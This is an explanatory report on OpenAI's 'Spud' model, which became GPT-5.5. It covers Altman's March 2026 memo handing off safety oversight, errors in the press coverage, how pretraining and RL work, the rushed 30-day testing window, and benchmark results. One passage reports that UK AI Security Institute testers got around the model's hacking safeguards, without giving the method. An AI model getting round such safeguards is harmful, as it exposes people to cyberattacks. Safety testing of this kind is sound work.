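# OpenAI's "Spud" model and Sam Altman's withdrawal from safety oversight, March 2026

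## What did Sam Altman tell OpenAI's staff on 24 March 2026?

On Tuesday 24 March 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, wrote to staff that the company had finished pretraining a new model, codenamed Spud. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of a model's training. Altman would no longer directly oversee the safety teams, who test and limit what OpenAI's models do, or the security teams, who protect the company's models, data and systems from theft and intrusion. OpenAI would also rename its product organisation AGI Deployment (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and close its video app, Sora. It released Spud to the public on 23 April as GPT-5.5.

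Altman co-founded OpenAI and runs it. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, is its president. Mark Chen became chief research officer exactly a year before the memo, when Altman announced in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) that Chen would push the frontier "in capability and safety". Fidji Simo, Altman's second-in-command, ran the company's products. She had headed the Facebook app and then been chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

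The memo came while OpenAI was changing its commercial strategy. The company was preparing for a possible stock-market listing and losing ground to Anthropic in tools for programmers and businesses. A week earlier Simo had told employees that the company was "orienting aggressively" towards high-productivity uses and pausing its "side quests", as Axios reported in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Staff had also heard that ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the web browser Atlas would merge into one desktop "superapp".

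### How the memo became known

Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati broke the story the same day in The Information, a subscription technology news site, under the headline *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*. Many readers learned of their reporting second-hand. Parekh's newsletter post *AI: OpenAI trims AI Applications down to 'AGI' basics* reproduced long passages of the article. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* summarized it in a few sentences, which other sites then used as their source.

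The journalist Alex Heath gave a matching account in his newsletter, Sources. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026) describes the new reporting lines, Simo's new title and the end of Spud's pretraining, and includes two of the phrases that The Information had quoted. Heath had spent part of the day at OpenAI's headquarters and did not credit The Information, so he is probably an independent source for what Altman wrote. His newsletter is dated 25 March and describes the reorganisation as happening "today", but the other reports date it to Tuesday the 24th.

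Reporters disagreed about the form of the announcement. Palazzolo and Efrati called it a memo. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it's pulling the plug on Sora* (2026) called it an email, and the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*, described Altman as "writing" to staff. Axios, in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), said employees learned of the changes at a meeting. Both can be true, since companies often hold a meeting and send a written message on the same day. The direct quotations come from a written text.

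The text of Altman's message to staff is not public. Neither The Information nor Heath posted a copy, and only a few phrases are known. OpenAI's public comments that day were about Sora. A spokesperson told Axios that Sora's research team would continue working on world simulation to benefit robotics, but Axios relied on The Information for the change in safety oversight. Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026) attributed the change to Altman himself, also without comment from the company. OpenAI did not announce the handover, so the evidence for it is good reporting by several outlets.

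### What Altman wrote, item by item

The table separates the words that The Information put in quotation marks from its reporters' paraphrase, as Parekh reproduced them.

| Subject | Reporters' paraphrase | Altman's quoted words |
|---|---|---|
| Spud | OpenAI has finished pretraining the model and expects a result soon; the team believes in its economic effect | "very strong model"; "a few weeks"; "can really accelerate the economy"; "Things are moving faster than many of us expected" |
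| Altman's own work | He gives up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres | "building datacenters at unprecedented scale" |
| Safety | The team moves into the research organisation under Chen | none |
| Security | The team moves into Brockman's organisation | "scaling", the organisation's name |
| Products | Simo's organisation gets a new name | "AGI Deployment" |
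| Sora | The app and the developers' version close, ChatGPT gets no video feature, and the freed computing capacity goes to running Spud | none |
| Sora's researchers | They stay on and change direction | "prioritize longer-term world simulation research especially as it pertains to robotics" |

The right-hand column is empty for safety because everything known about that handover is paraphrase. Palazzolo and Efrati used their own word when they wrote that Altman had "relinquished" direct oversight. Reuters reported more neutrally that the teams would no longer report directly to him. Both accounts describe a change in who manages the teams. The published fragments don't cover who may approve or stop the release of a model, though a reader of the headlines could easily have assumed that this had changed too.

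The reason for the change is better documented. The Information and Heath agree that Altman wanted time for raising money and for construction. He did not explain "supply chains", which was also on his list, and Palazzolo and Efrati could only point to what OpenAI was already doing. It was designing its own server chips and discussing deals for its own data centres and power, though it had lately turned towards renting more cloud servers. When Simo arrived in 2025 to run the applications business, Altman stepped back to concentrate on research, computing capacity and safety, according to Сизов (2026), in *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch. Ten months after her appointment was announced, safety was no longer one of the areas it was meant to free him to work on.

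Altman was more cautious about Spud than later accounts suggest. He expected to *have* a very strong model in a few weeks, which is a forecast about training and leaves the public release date open. He credited the claim about the economy to the team, but The Decoder left out the words "the team believes", and its headline presented the phrase as Altman's own description of the model. The difference is small, since he plainly endorsed the view, but anyone testing his predictions needs the original wording.

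When Simo's organisation was renamed, her title changed from chief executive of applications to chief executive of AGI deployment, a role that Heath summed up as "essentially everything else". OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody reported Altman saying in the memo that Spud met that definition.

Most of the day's coverage was about Sora, largely because its closure ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney. For Altman's staff, the closure was also a decision about computing capacity. In a message on OpenAI's internal Slack, Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, responded to the announcement by praising his team and describing its next task, developing systems that learn to simulate arbitrary environments. He left OpenAI less than four weeks later.

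### Errors that spread

Altman told staff on 24 March that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud, perhaps hours or weeks earlier. Several sites gave 24 March itself as the day pretraining ended, which the reporting does not support. One of them, the website of the training company Enterprise DNA, wrote that Altman confirmed it "the same day". Because pretraining may have ended earlier, the 30 days from memo to release are only the minimum time OpenAI took to turn the pretrained model into a product.

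Some reports made a larger mistake by calling the model GPT-6. In March outsiders knew it only by its codename, and many assumed that a big new model would be called GPT-6. AutoKaam's *2M-Token GPT-6 Torches Anthropic's Lead* used that name as if OpenAI had announced it. *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, from Lao Guo's Learning Space, described a launch on 14 April that never happened, and gave a count of 5 to 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a cost of over $20 billion. OpenAI released the model on 23 April as GPT-5.5, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified it as Spud. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, is a different model.

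The confusion was somewhat understandable. Expectations were very high. Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, a Bloomberg column of 7 April, that for OpenAI "everything is riding on" Spud. Brockman had described it on 2 April as "a new base", which sounds like a new generation. OpenAI can also choose names late. According to a later report on the tracking page *GPT 6*, the company had not yet decided whether to call Astra GPT 6 or give it a number in the GPT-5 series, such as GPT 5.7.

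The third error, in Chen's title, changed the meaning of the handover. SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026), a satirical piece published two days after the memo, called him "Chief Risk Officer". It compared him to a banker deciding how much exposure to take in subprime mortgages, and concluded that OpenAI now treated safety as a question of liability. The most likely source of the error is the abbreviation CRO, which at OpenAI could mean chief research officer (Chen) or chief revenue officer (Denise Dresser, at the time), but never chief risk officer. A risk officer is normally independent of the people who build and sell the product, whereas Chen led the research organisation that builds the models. Critics of the arrangement could therefore question whether the same executive should answer for both a model's progress and its safety.

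SiliconSnark also quoted a phrase about "building data centers at a massive scale", but The Information's quotation has "unprecedented scale". The altered version probably came through a paraphrase or a translation, which is a good reason to check Palazzolo and Efrati's wording before relying on any single word of the memo.

### Timeline

- 24 March 2026: Altman announced the changes to staff, and OpenAI said publicly that it would close Sora.
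- 31 March: OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?*.
- 3 April: Axios reported that Simo was taking medical leave and that Brockman would run the product organisation in her absence.
- 17 April: Peebles and Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science project, announced that they were leaving, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).
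- 23 April: OpenAI released Spud in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and opened it to outside developers a day later.
- 26 April: OpenAI's closing date for the Sora app, according to the technology site Vucense, with the developers' version to follow on 24 September.
- 9 July: Simo gave up her post because of chronic illness, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*.
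- 10 July: Brockman's control of the product business became permanent, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026).
- 11 July: Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president.
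- 14 August: Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) counted the head of ethics, the chief futurist and the chief revenue officer among further departures.
- 17 August: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks in July; OpenAI disputed it and said that the team remained.
- 18 August: OpenAI published a post on pacing the development of models with critical cyber capabilities.
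- 1 September: OpenAI published "Path to Astra", on the next model's critical capabilities and safeguards.
- 3 September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

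## What does it mean to finish pretraining a model?

A developer that has finished pretraining has a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The Information reported that OpenAI had completed Spud's "initial development", a fair description because the company still had to turn the model into a product. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the remaining steps were reinforcement learning (RL) and then "the last mile of behavior and usability". He used "post-training" only for that last mile, but most researchers use it for all training after pretraining, including RL.

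### From raw text to a base model

Pretraining starts with data. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used public internet material and data from partners, users and human trainers, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The company filtered this material for quality, reduced the personal information in it and screened out some harmful content, so it made some safety decisions before training began. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

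During pretraining the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program checks the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty called the loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(correct token, given the text before it)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the model's probability. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 on that token, and a model that is nearly certain of it has a loss near zero. After each batch of text, the program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that a model with a billion parameters finished pretraining with a loss of 2.61, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the correct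 token.

Predicting the next line of a physics solution takes some physics, so the model picks up a great deal of knowledge by learning to predict text, but getting at that knowledge is harder. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested its base models on mathematics with eight worked examples in front of each question, because the models couldn't reliably follow a plain instruction to answer.

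Developers often add mid-training, in which the model predicts tokens in carefully chosen material such as mathematics and code. Only some developers count this as part of pretraining. OpenAI hasn't said whether Altman was counting it, so "finished pretraining" could leave slightly more or less work to do.

### What the later stages add

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on examples of good answers. It teaches the model to respond in a useful format, but Bansal and colleagues found that it also lowered their models' scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while RL left the scores almost unchanged.

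In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. RL is easiest to use when a computer can check the answer. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess puzzles and gave a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI uses RL to train its models to reason at length before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

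Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. Some have found that a base model solves as many problems as its RL-trained version when given enough attempts, which suggests that RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made correct moves that had been very unlikely more probable, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

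Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what RL can achieve depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, RL can make that solution common. If it has all the component skills but never combines them, every attempt earns zero reward and there is little to learn from. In Qu's experiments with three small models, RL failed in exactly this situation, and a modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough to get RL working. A base model without the component skills needs more training on them first. The model that pretraining produces therefore matters a lot, even though most users never see it.

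Safety training is part of post-training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests for clearly harmful actions such as deploying malware or stealing passwords, and to follow rules about asking for confirmation when it operates a computer. The company also monitors conversations and blocks some answers with separate programs, which it can change without retraining the model.

The developer tests the model to measure what it can do and to check whether people can get round the safeguards. To release the model, the developer settles on a version, decides who gets access to which abilities and starts running the model for customers. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5.

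### Which stages can overlap

A developer saves checkpoints throughout pretraining and can try later stages of training on them. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to its checkpoints. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs this early failed to improve. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by RL.

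Developers can also mix the stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares separate stages with a method that blends mid-training data into the RL updates. The blended method was more accurate at small and large computing budgets, but separate stages remained competitive at medium budgets on problems similar to those in training.

Developers can have safeguards and test suites ready before a model is finished, since much of the work carries over from earlier models. The main exception is testing the exact model that will go on sale, which can't start until its training ends.

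### How much computing pretraining takes

A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses this rule to estimate that pretraining a small academic model with 4 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens would cost about $26,000 on rented chips.

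Here is an invented example on the scale of a leading company. The numbers are not estimates for Spud.

- The model uses 10¹² (a trillion) parameters for each token and trains on 3 × 10¹³ (30 trillion) tokens.
- Pretraining takes 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.
- A cluster that sustains 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second needs 3.6 million seconds, or about 42 days.

A chip's sustained speed is lower than its top speed because it spends much of its time waiting for data. To convert operations into cost, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes that pretraining runs at 15–35% of a chip's top speed. With the Nvidia H800, the chip Epoch AI uses as its standard, the invented cluster would need about 145,000 chips at 35% and 337,000 at 15%. It would need fewer newer chips, such as those in the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 systems that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.5, because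 each is faster.

The formula uses active parameters, those used to process a given token. Many large models are divided into "experts" and run only a few of them at a time. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, so using the total in the formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 33.

The rule also covers only the pretraining run. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

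RL adds to the compute used in pretraining, and its share has been growing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Shen and colleagues estimated that the best share for RL rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a chess model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, so the trend is more useful than the percentages.

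On the invented cluster, RL would take about a day and a half if it used the same proportion of compute as DeepSeek's. At 28% of total compute, it would take 16 days, more than half of a 30-day schedule. It would take longer in practice because chips run less efficiently during RL.

### What a developer can know at this point

Loss is the most predictable thing about a large model. In 2020 and 2022, researchers led by Kaplan and then Hoffmann found that it falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. These regularities are called scaling laws, and a common form is:

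L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and A, B, a and b are constants. A developer trains a series of small models, fits the constants to their results, and uses them to forecast the large model's loss. The developer finds out whether the forecast was right when pretraining ends.

A low pretraining loss also suggests that a model will do well after RL. Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss predicted the chess models' scores after RL, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99 depending on the amount of RL. Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster during RL. The same pattern appeared in a mathematics model with a billion parameters.

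*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* gives a reason not to rely on loss alone. It compares versions of a model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Two versions with slightly worse losses, 2.62 and 2.71 against 2.61, did noticeably better after fine-tuning. This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' result, because they mostly varied model size and the amount of data. Loss is a good guide to those differences but is less reliable for comparing models trained in different ways.

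RL has scaling laws too, but a developer has to start RL before it can use them. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R is the success rate after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the first half was enough to predict the second half closely. But the ceiling depended on the method, and using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer with a finished base model and a new RL method doesn't yet know what the ceiling will be.

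Skill at a particular task is harder to forecast than loss. Bansal and colleagues got much larger RL gains on difficult mathematics by adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining than by making the model four times larger. They also found that how often the base model gets a problem right at least once in several attempts, which takes little compute to measure, is a fairly good sign of how well it will do after RL.

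Dangerous abilities are even harder to predict, because they can depend on whether a model persists through a long task, which tools it has and how much computing it may use per attempt. Nobody could have told from the pretraining loss, for example, how GPT-5.5 would perform on hacking tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its performance kept improving with more tokens, up to the institute's limits of 50 million per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

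### What Altman's confidence could rest on

By 24 March Altman probably had good reason to expect "a very strong model". OpenAI would have known how Spud's loss compared with the forecast and how the base model did on test problems, and it may already have tried RL on earlier checkpoints. The system card doesn't give Spud's loss or its number of parameters, so outsiders can't check this.

OpenAI also had a well-practised RL process to apply. According to the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. That may be slightly overstated, since Brockman gave better base models much of the credit for the jump in coding ability in December 2025. But OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, states that Spud "is not a modification or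 a fine-tune of a prior model". Brockman told Kantrowitz that better pretraining makes every later step easier, which fits the research. A stronger base model and a tested RL process together give good reason for optimism.

The claim that Spud could "really accelerate the economy" was a business forecast with much weaker support. No measurement at the end of pretraining shows whether a model will finish a long office task without supervision, or whether companies will pay for it and reorganise work around it. The team could still reasonably believe the claim based on experience with earlier models.

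### Thirty days from memo to release

| Date in 2026 | Days after the memo | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 0 | Altman tells staff that Spud has finished pretraining |
| 2 April | 9 | SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, starts testing two pre-release checkpoints |
| 9 April | 16 | SecureBio finishes its tests |
| 23 April | 30 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex |
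| 24 April | 31 | OpenAI opens it to outside developers and adds their safeguards to the system card |

If OpenAI had done all of Spud's post-training after the memo, it would have had nine days to produce something worth testing. The checkpoints SecureBio tested already refused high-risk biology requests consistently, so they had been through a good deal of safety training. OpenAI may have worked very fast, but more likely it had started post-training on earlier checkpoints or had finished pretraining some time before Altman announced it.

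OpenAI had little time to test the finished model. SecureBio tested checkpoints that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its tests on the released version. OpenAI therefore probably settled on the final model after 2 April, which left at most three weeks to test it, and perhaps only a few days. Two weeks passed between the end of SecureBio's work and the release. That was enough time to adjust a filter or do more safety training, but not to redo pretraining if a tester found a serious problem with what the model had learned.

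The safeguards had a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the protections against hacking, and OpenAI changed them in response. The institute then couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received was set up incorrectly. The system card doesn't explain why nobody fixed this before release. Lack of time is a plausible reason. Epoch AI thinks market pressure had already limited the time OpenAI spent scaling up GPT-5's training.

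Still, 30 days is not the total time OpenAI spent on testing. The company could have tested earlier checkpoints privately, and its staff used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 for their own coding work. It also reported working with outside experts "for months" on safeguards against hacking, which it first introduced with GPT-5.2 in December. SecureBio's tests are the only outside tests with dates in the system card, so the other groups may have started earlier or later. The most useful missing date is when OpenAI began RL on Spud, because it would show how much of the work was done when Altman wrote to staff.

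## What kind of model was Spud?

Spud was GPT-5.5, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI aimed at long computer tasks such as programming, research and office work. Greg Brockman confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5 on release day, 23 April 2026, on Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026). Some observers had doubted it because a month seemed too short a time between the end of pretraining and a public release. They suspected that Spud was a bigger model still to come.

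Paying users of ChatGPT and Codex got the model first. OpenAI released it a day later through the API, which outside developers use to build on the model, because API access needed different safeguards. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version for harder questions, came out alongside the standard one. The launch came seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and a week after Anthropic released its latest model, Claude Opus 4.7.

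### Was it the first new base since GPT-4.5?

Three weeks before the release, Brockman told Kantrowitz that "maybe two years worth of research" was coming to fruition in Spud. He was referring to the research behind the model, not the time OpenAI had spent building it. When the podcast's host asked in April whether the company had planned the model that far ahead, Brockman answered that Spud combines many research ideas, which mature at different speeds. He also expected it to have "big model smell", the sense that a larger model understands what people want with less explanation.

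On release day, The Next Web reported, without giving a source, that OpenAI had not fully retrained a base model since GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. OpenAI has confirmed that Spud has a new base. Brockman called it "a new pretrain", and the company's disclosure under EU law rules out a modified version of an older model. But OpenAI has not confirmed that Spud was the first new base since GPT-4.5.

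The evidence conflicts on whether Spud was OpenAI's first new base model since GPT-4.5. According to SemiAnalysis, the GPT-5 series still used GPT-4o's base, which supports The Next Web's claim that it was. But Brockman credited better base models for the December 2025 jump in coding, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month. If GPT-5.2 had a new base, Spud was at least the second since GPT-4.5. Brockman may have been speaking loosely, but the evidence only supports calling Spud "a new base model".

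### Design, speed and price

OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 together with the machines that would train and run it, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems. Each system links 72 chips so closely that they work as one large processor, which suits models too big for an ordinary eight-chip server.

Bigger models usually respond more slowly, but OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 took no longer per token than GPT-5.4, partly because of better software for running the model. OpenAI had been dividing the work on each chip into a fixed number of pieces, whatever the mix of large and small requests. Its engineers had Codex analyse several weeks of traffic and write rules for dividing the work more flexibly, which sped up token generation by over 20%.

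GPT-5.5's API price was $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice GPT-5.4's. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.5 made up for this by using "significantly fewer tokens" on the same Codex tasks, though it gave no percentage. At double the price, a task becomes cheaper only if the model uses less than half as many tokens. A hypothetical job with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $0.80 with GPT-5.4 and $1.60 with GPT-5.5, or $1.12 if GPT-5.5 needed 30% fewer tokens.

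OpenAI promised only that GPT-5.5 would deliver better results with fewer tokens for most users, not the "lower total cost in most workflows" that The Next Web reported. Its claim about cost was that GPT-5.5 cost half as much to run as competing frontier models on a coding index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

OpenAI has not published GPT-5.5's parameter count or training compute. The higher price, the choice of hardware and Brockman's remark about "big model smell" all suggest that it was larger than GPT-5.4, but this evidence is indirect, and a company can raise a price for other reasons. No credible outside estimate of its parameter count exists. The figure of 5 to 6 trillion came from the same web page as the claim of a launch on 14 April, which did not happen.

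In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman later described GPT-6 Astra's training as OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Spud's training therefore used at most 100,000 chips at once. We can't calculate its total compute from this without knowing how long the run lasted.

### What it could do

OpenAI published several dozen scores with the model. These seven show both its strengths and its weak spots.

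| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out multi-step jobs by typing commands into a computer | 82.7% | 75.1% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix reported problems in real software projects | 58.6% | 57.7% | 64.3% | 54.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate ordinary desktop software | 78.7% | 75.0% | 78.0% | not given |
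| FrontierMath Tier 4, original version | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 35.4% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind unfamiliar visual puzzles | 85.0% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | Pick out the right one of eight similar passages in a very long text | 74.0% | 36.6% | 32.2% | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer expert questions from many academic fields | 41.4% | 39.8% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

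GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 at handling very long texts and barely better at fixing reported software problems. It beat Opus 4.7 on 12 of the 20 rows in OpenAI's tables that give scores for both. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, so a neutral selection might have shown a closer result.

The coding results are less contradictory than they look because Terminal-Bench tests planning and persistence across many commands, while SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can correctly change an existing program. Expert-SWE, OpenAI's private test, consists of coding tasks that would take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it, up from 68.5%, but nobody outside the company can check this.

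Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, ran a test closer to real work. He gave the model a broken program that one of his best engineers had already partly rewritten, to see whether it would produce a similar rewrite. GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.4 didn't. OpenAI chose this example for its launch post, so it shows what the model could do when it performed well.

People have often used FrontierMath, a set of problems mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, to measure AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest can take days. The model can run Python code while it works, and a program checks its final answer. Tier 4, the hardest set, had 48 problems when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, so the model's score of 35.4% means it solved 17, four more than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 19, just one more than GPT-5.4 Pro.

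OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, but there is little sign that this helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

GPT-5.5 also contributed to new mathematics. The Ramsey number R(s, t) is the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either s people who all know each other or t people who are all strangers. R(3, 3) is 6. Mathematicians know very few of these numbers exactly, so much of their work concerns how the numbers grow. An internal version of GPT-5.5, running inside custom software that customers didn't have, found a proof about the growth of "off-diagonal" Ramsey numbers, those in which s and t differ. OpenAI then had the proof verified in Lean,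 a language in which a computer checks every logical step.

### What outsiders measured

Artificial Analysis (2026) named GPT-5.5 the leading model on release day, but found that it trailed the best of its rivals on hallucination, the tendency to give false answers with confidence. Leigh-Ann Russell, chief information officer of the Bank of New York, however, told Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, that its resistance to hallucination was "really impressive". Both could be right, since a bank can give the model the relevant documents and a general-knowledge test usually doesn't. The benchmark is therefore the better guide to how the model behaves without them.

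GPT-5.5 did less well on LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous responses. It missed the top five in most categories, while Claude Opus models held the top places for text and code.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 159, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. Epoch AI has found that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137. At that rate the record would have reached 159 in April 2026, which is about when GPT-5.5 Pro arrived.

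METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes GPT-5.4 but lists GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it lacks the capacity to measure every release. A time horizon, a well-known measurement, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long human experts take over more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

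*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and made each model answer immediately, without written reasoning. Models like GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes, a length that has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Most of GPT-5.5's ability to handle longer work therefore depends on step-by-step reasoning and tool use, which reinforcement learning trains.

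### Was "very strong" fair?

Altman's phrase was fair. GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor on nearly every test OpenAI published, and overall it narrowly led the models available to the public. Anthropic had a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, but was keeping it from general release.

Altman had made a stronger claim in public about two weeks before the memo, when he told an infrastructure conference that OpenAI was training what he thought would be the best model in the world, "hopefully by a lot". *GPT 6* says he probably meant the model that became GPT-6. The timing also fits Spud, but if he meant that model, his prediction was too optimistic.

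The comparison with GPT-5.4 may understate what the new base can do. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 within three months, refining its methods each time. GPT-5.5 was the first product built on Spud's pretraining. Brockman had told Kantrowitz to expect "an early version of what we have coming". On release day he joked that GPT-5.5 was "a 0.1 improvement in some ways", but added that the number understated the improvement.

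### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best public model for eleven weeks. On 9 July the company released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna, with Sol the most capable. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited group of organisations. The table gives scores on tests that OpenAI or Epoch AI ran on several of these models.

| Test | GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
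|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised version | not given | about 75% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 73.3% | 85.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 82.7% | 84.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 92.8% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 96.0% |

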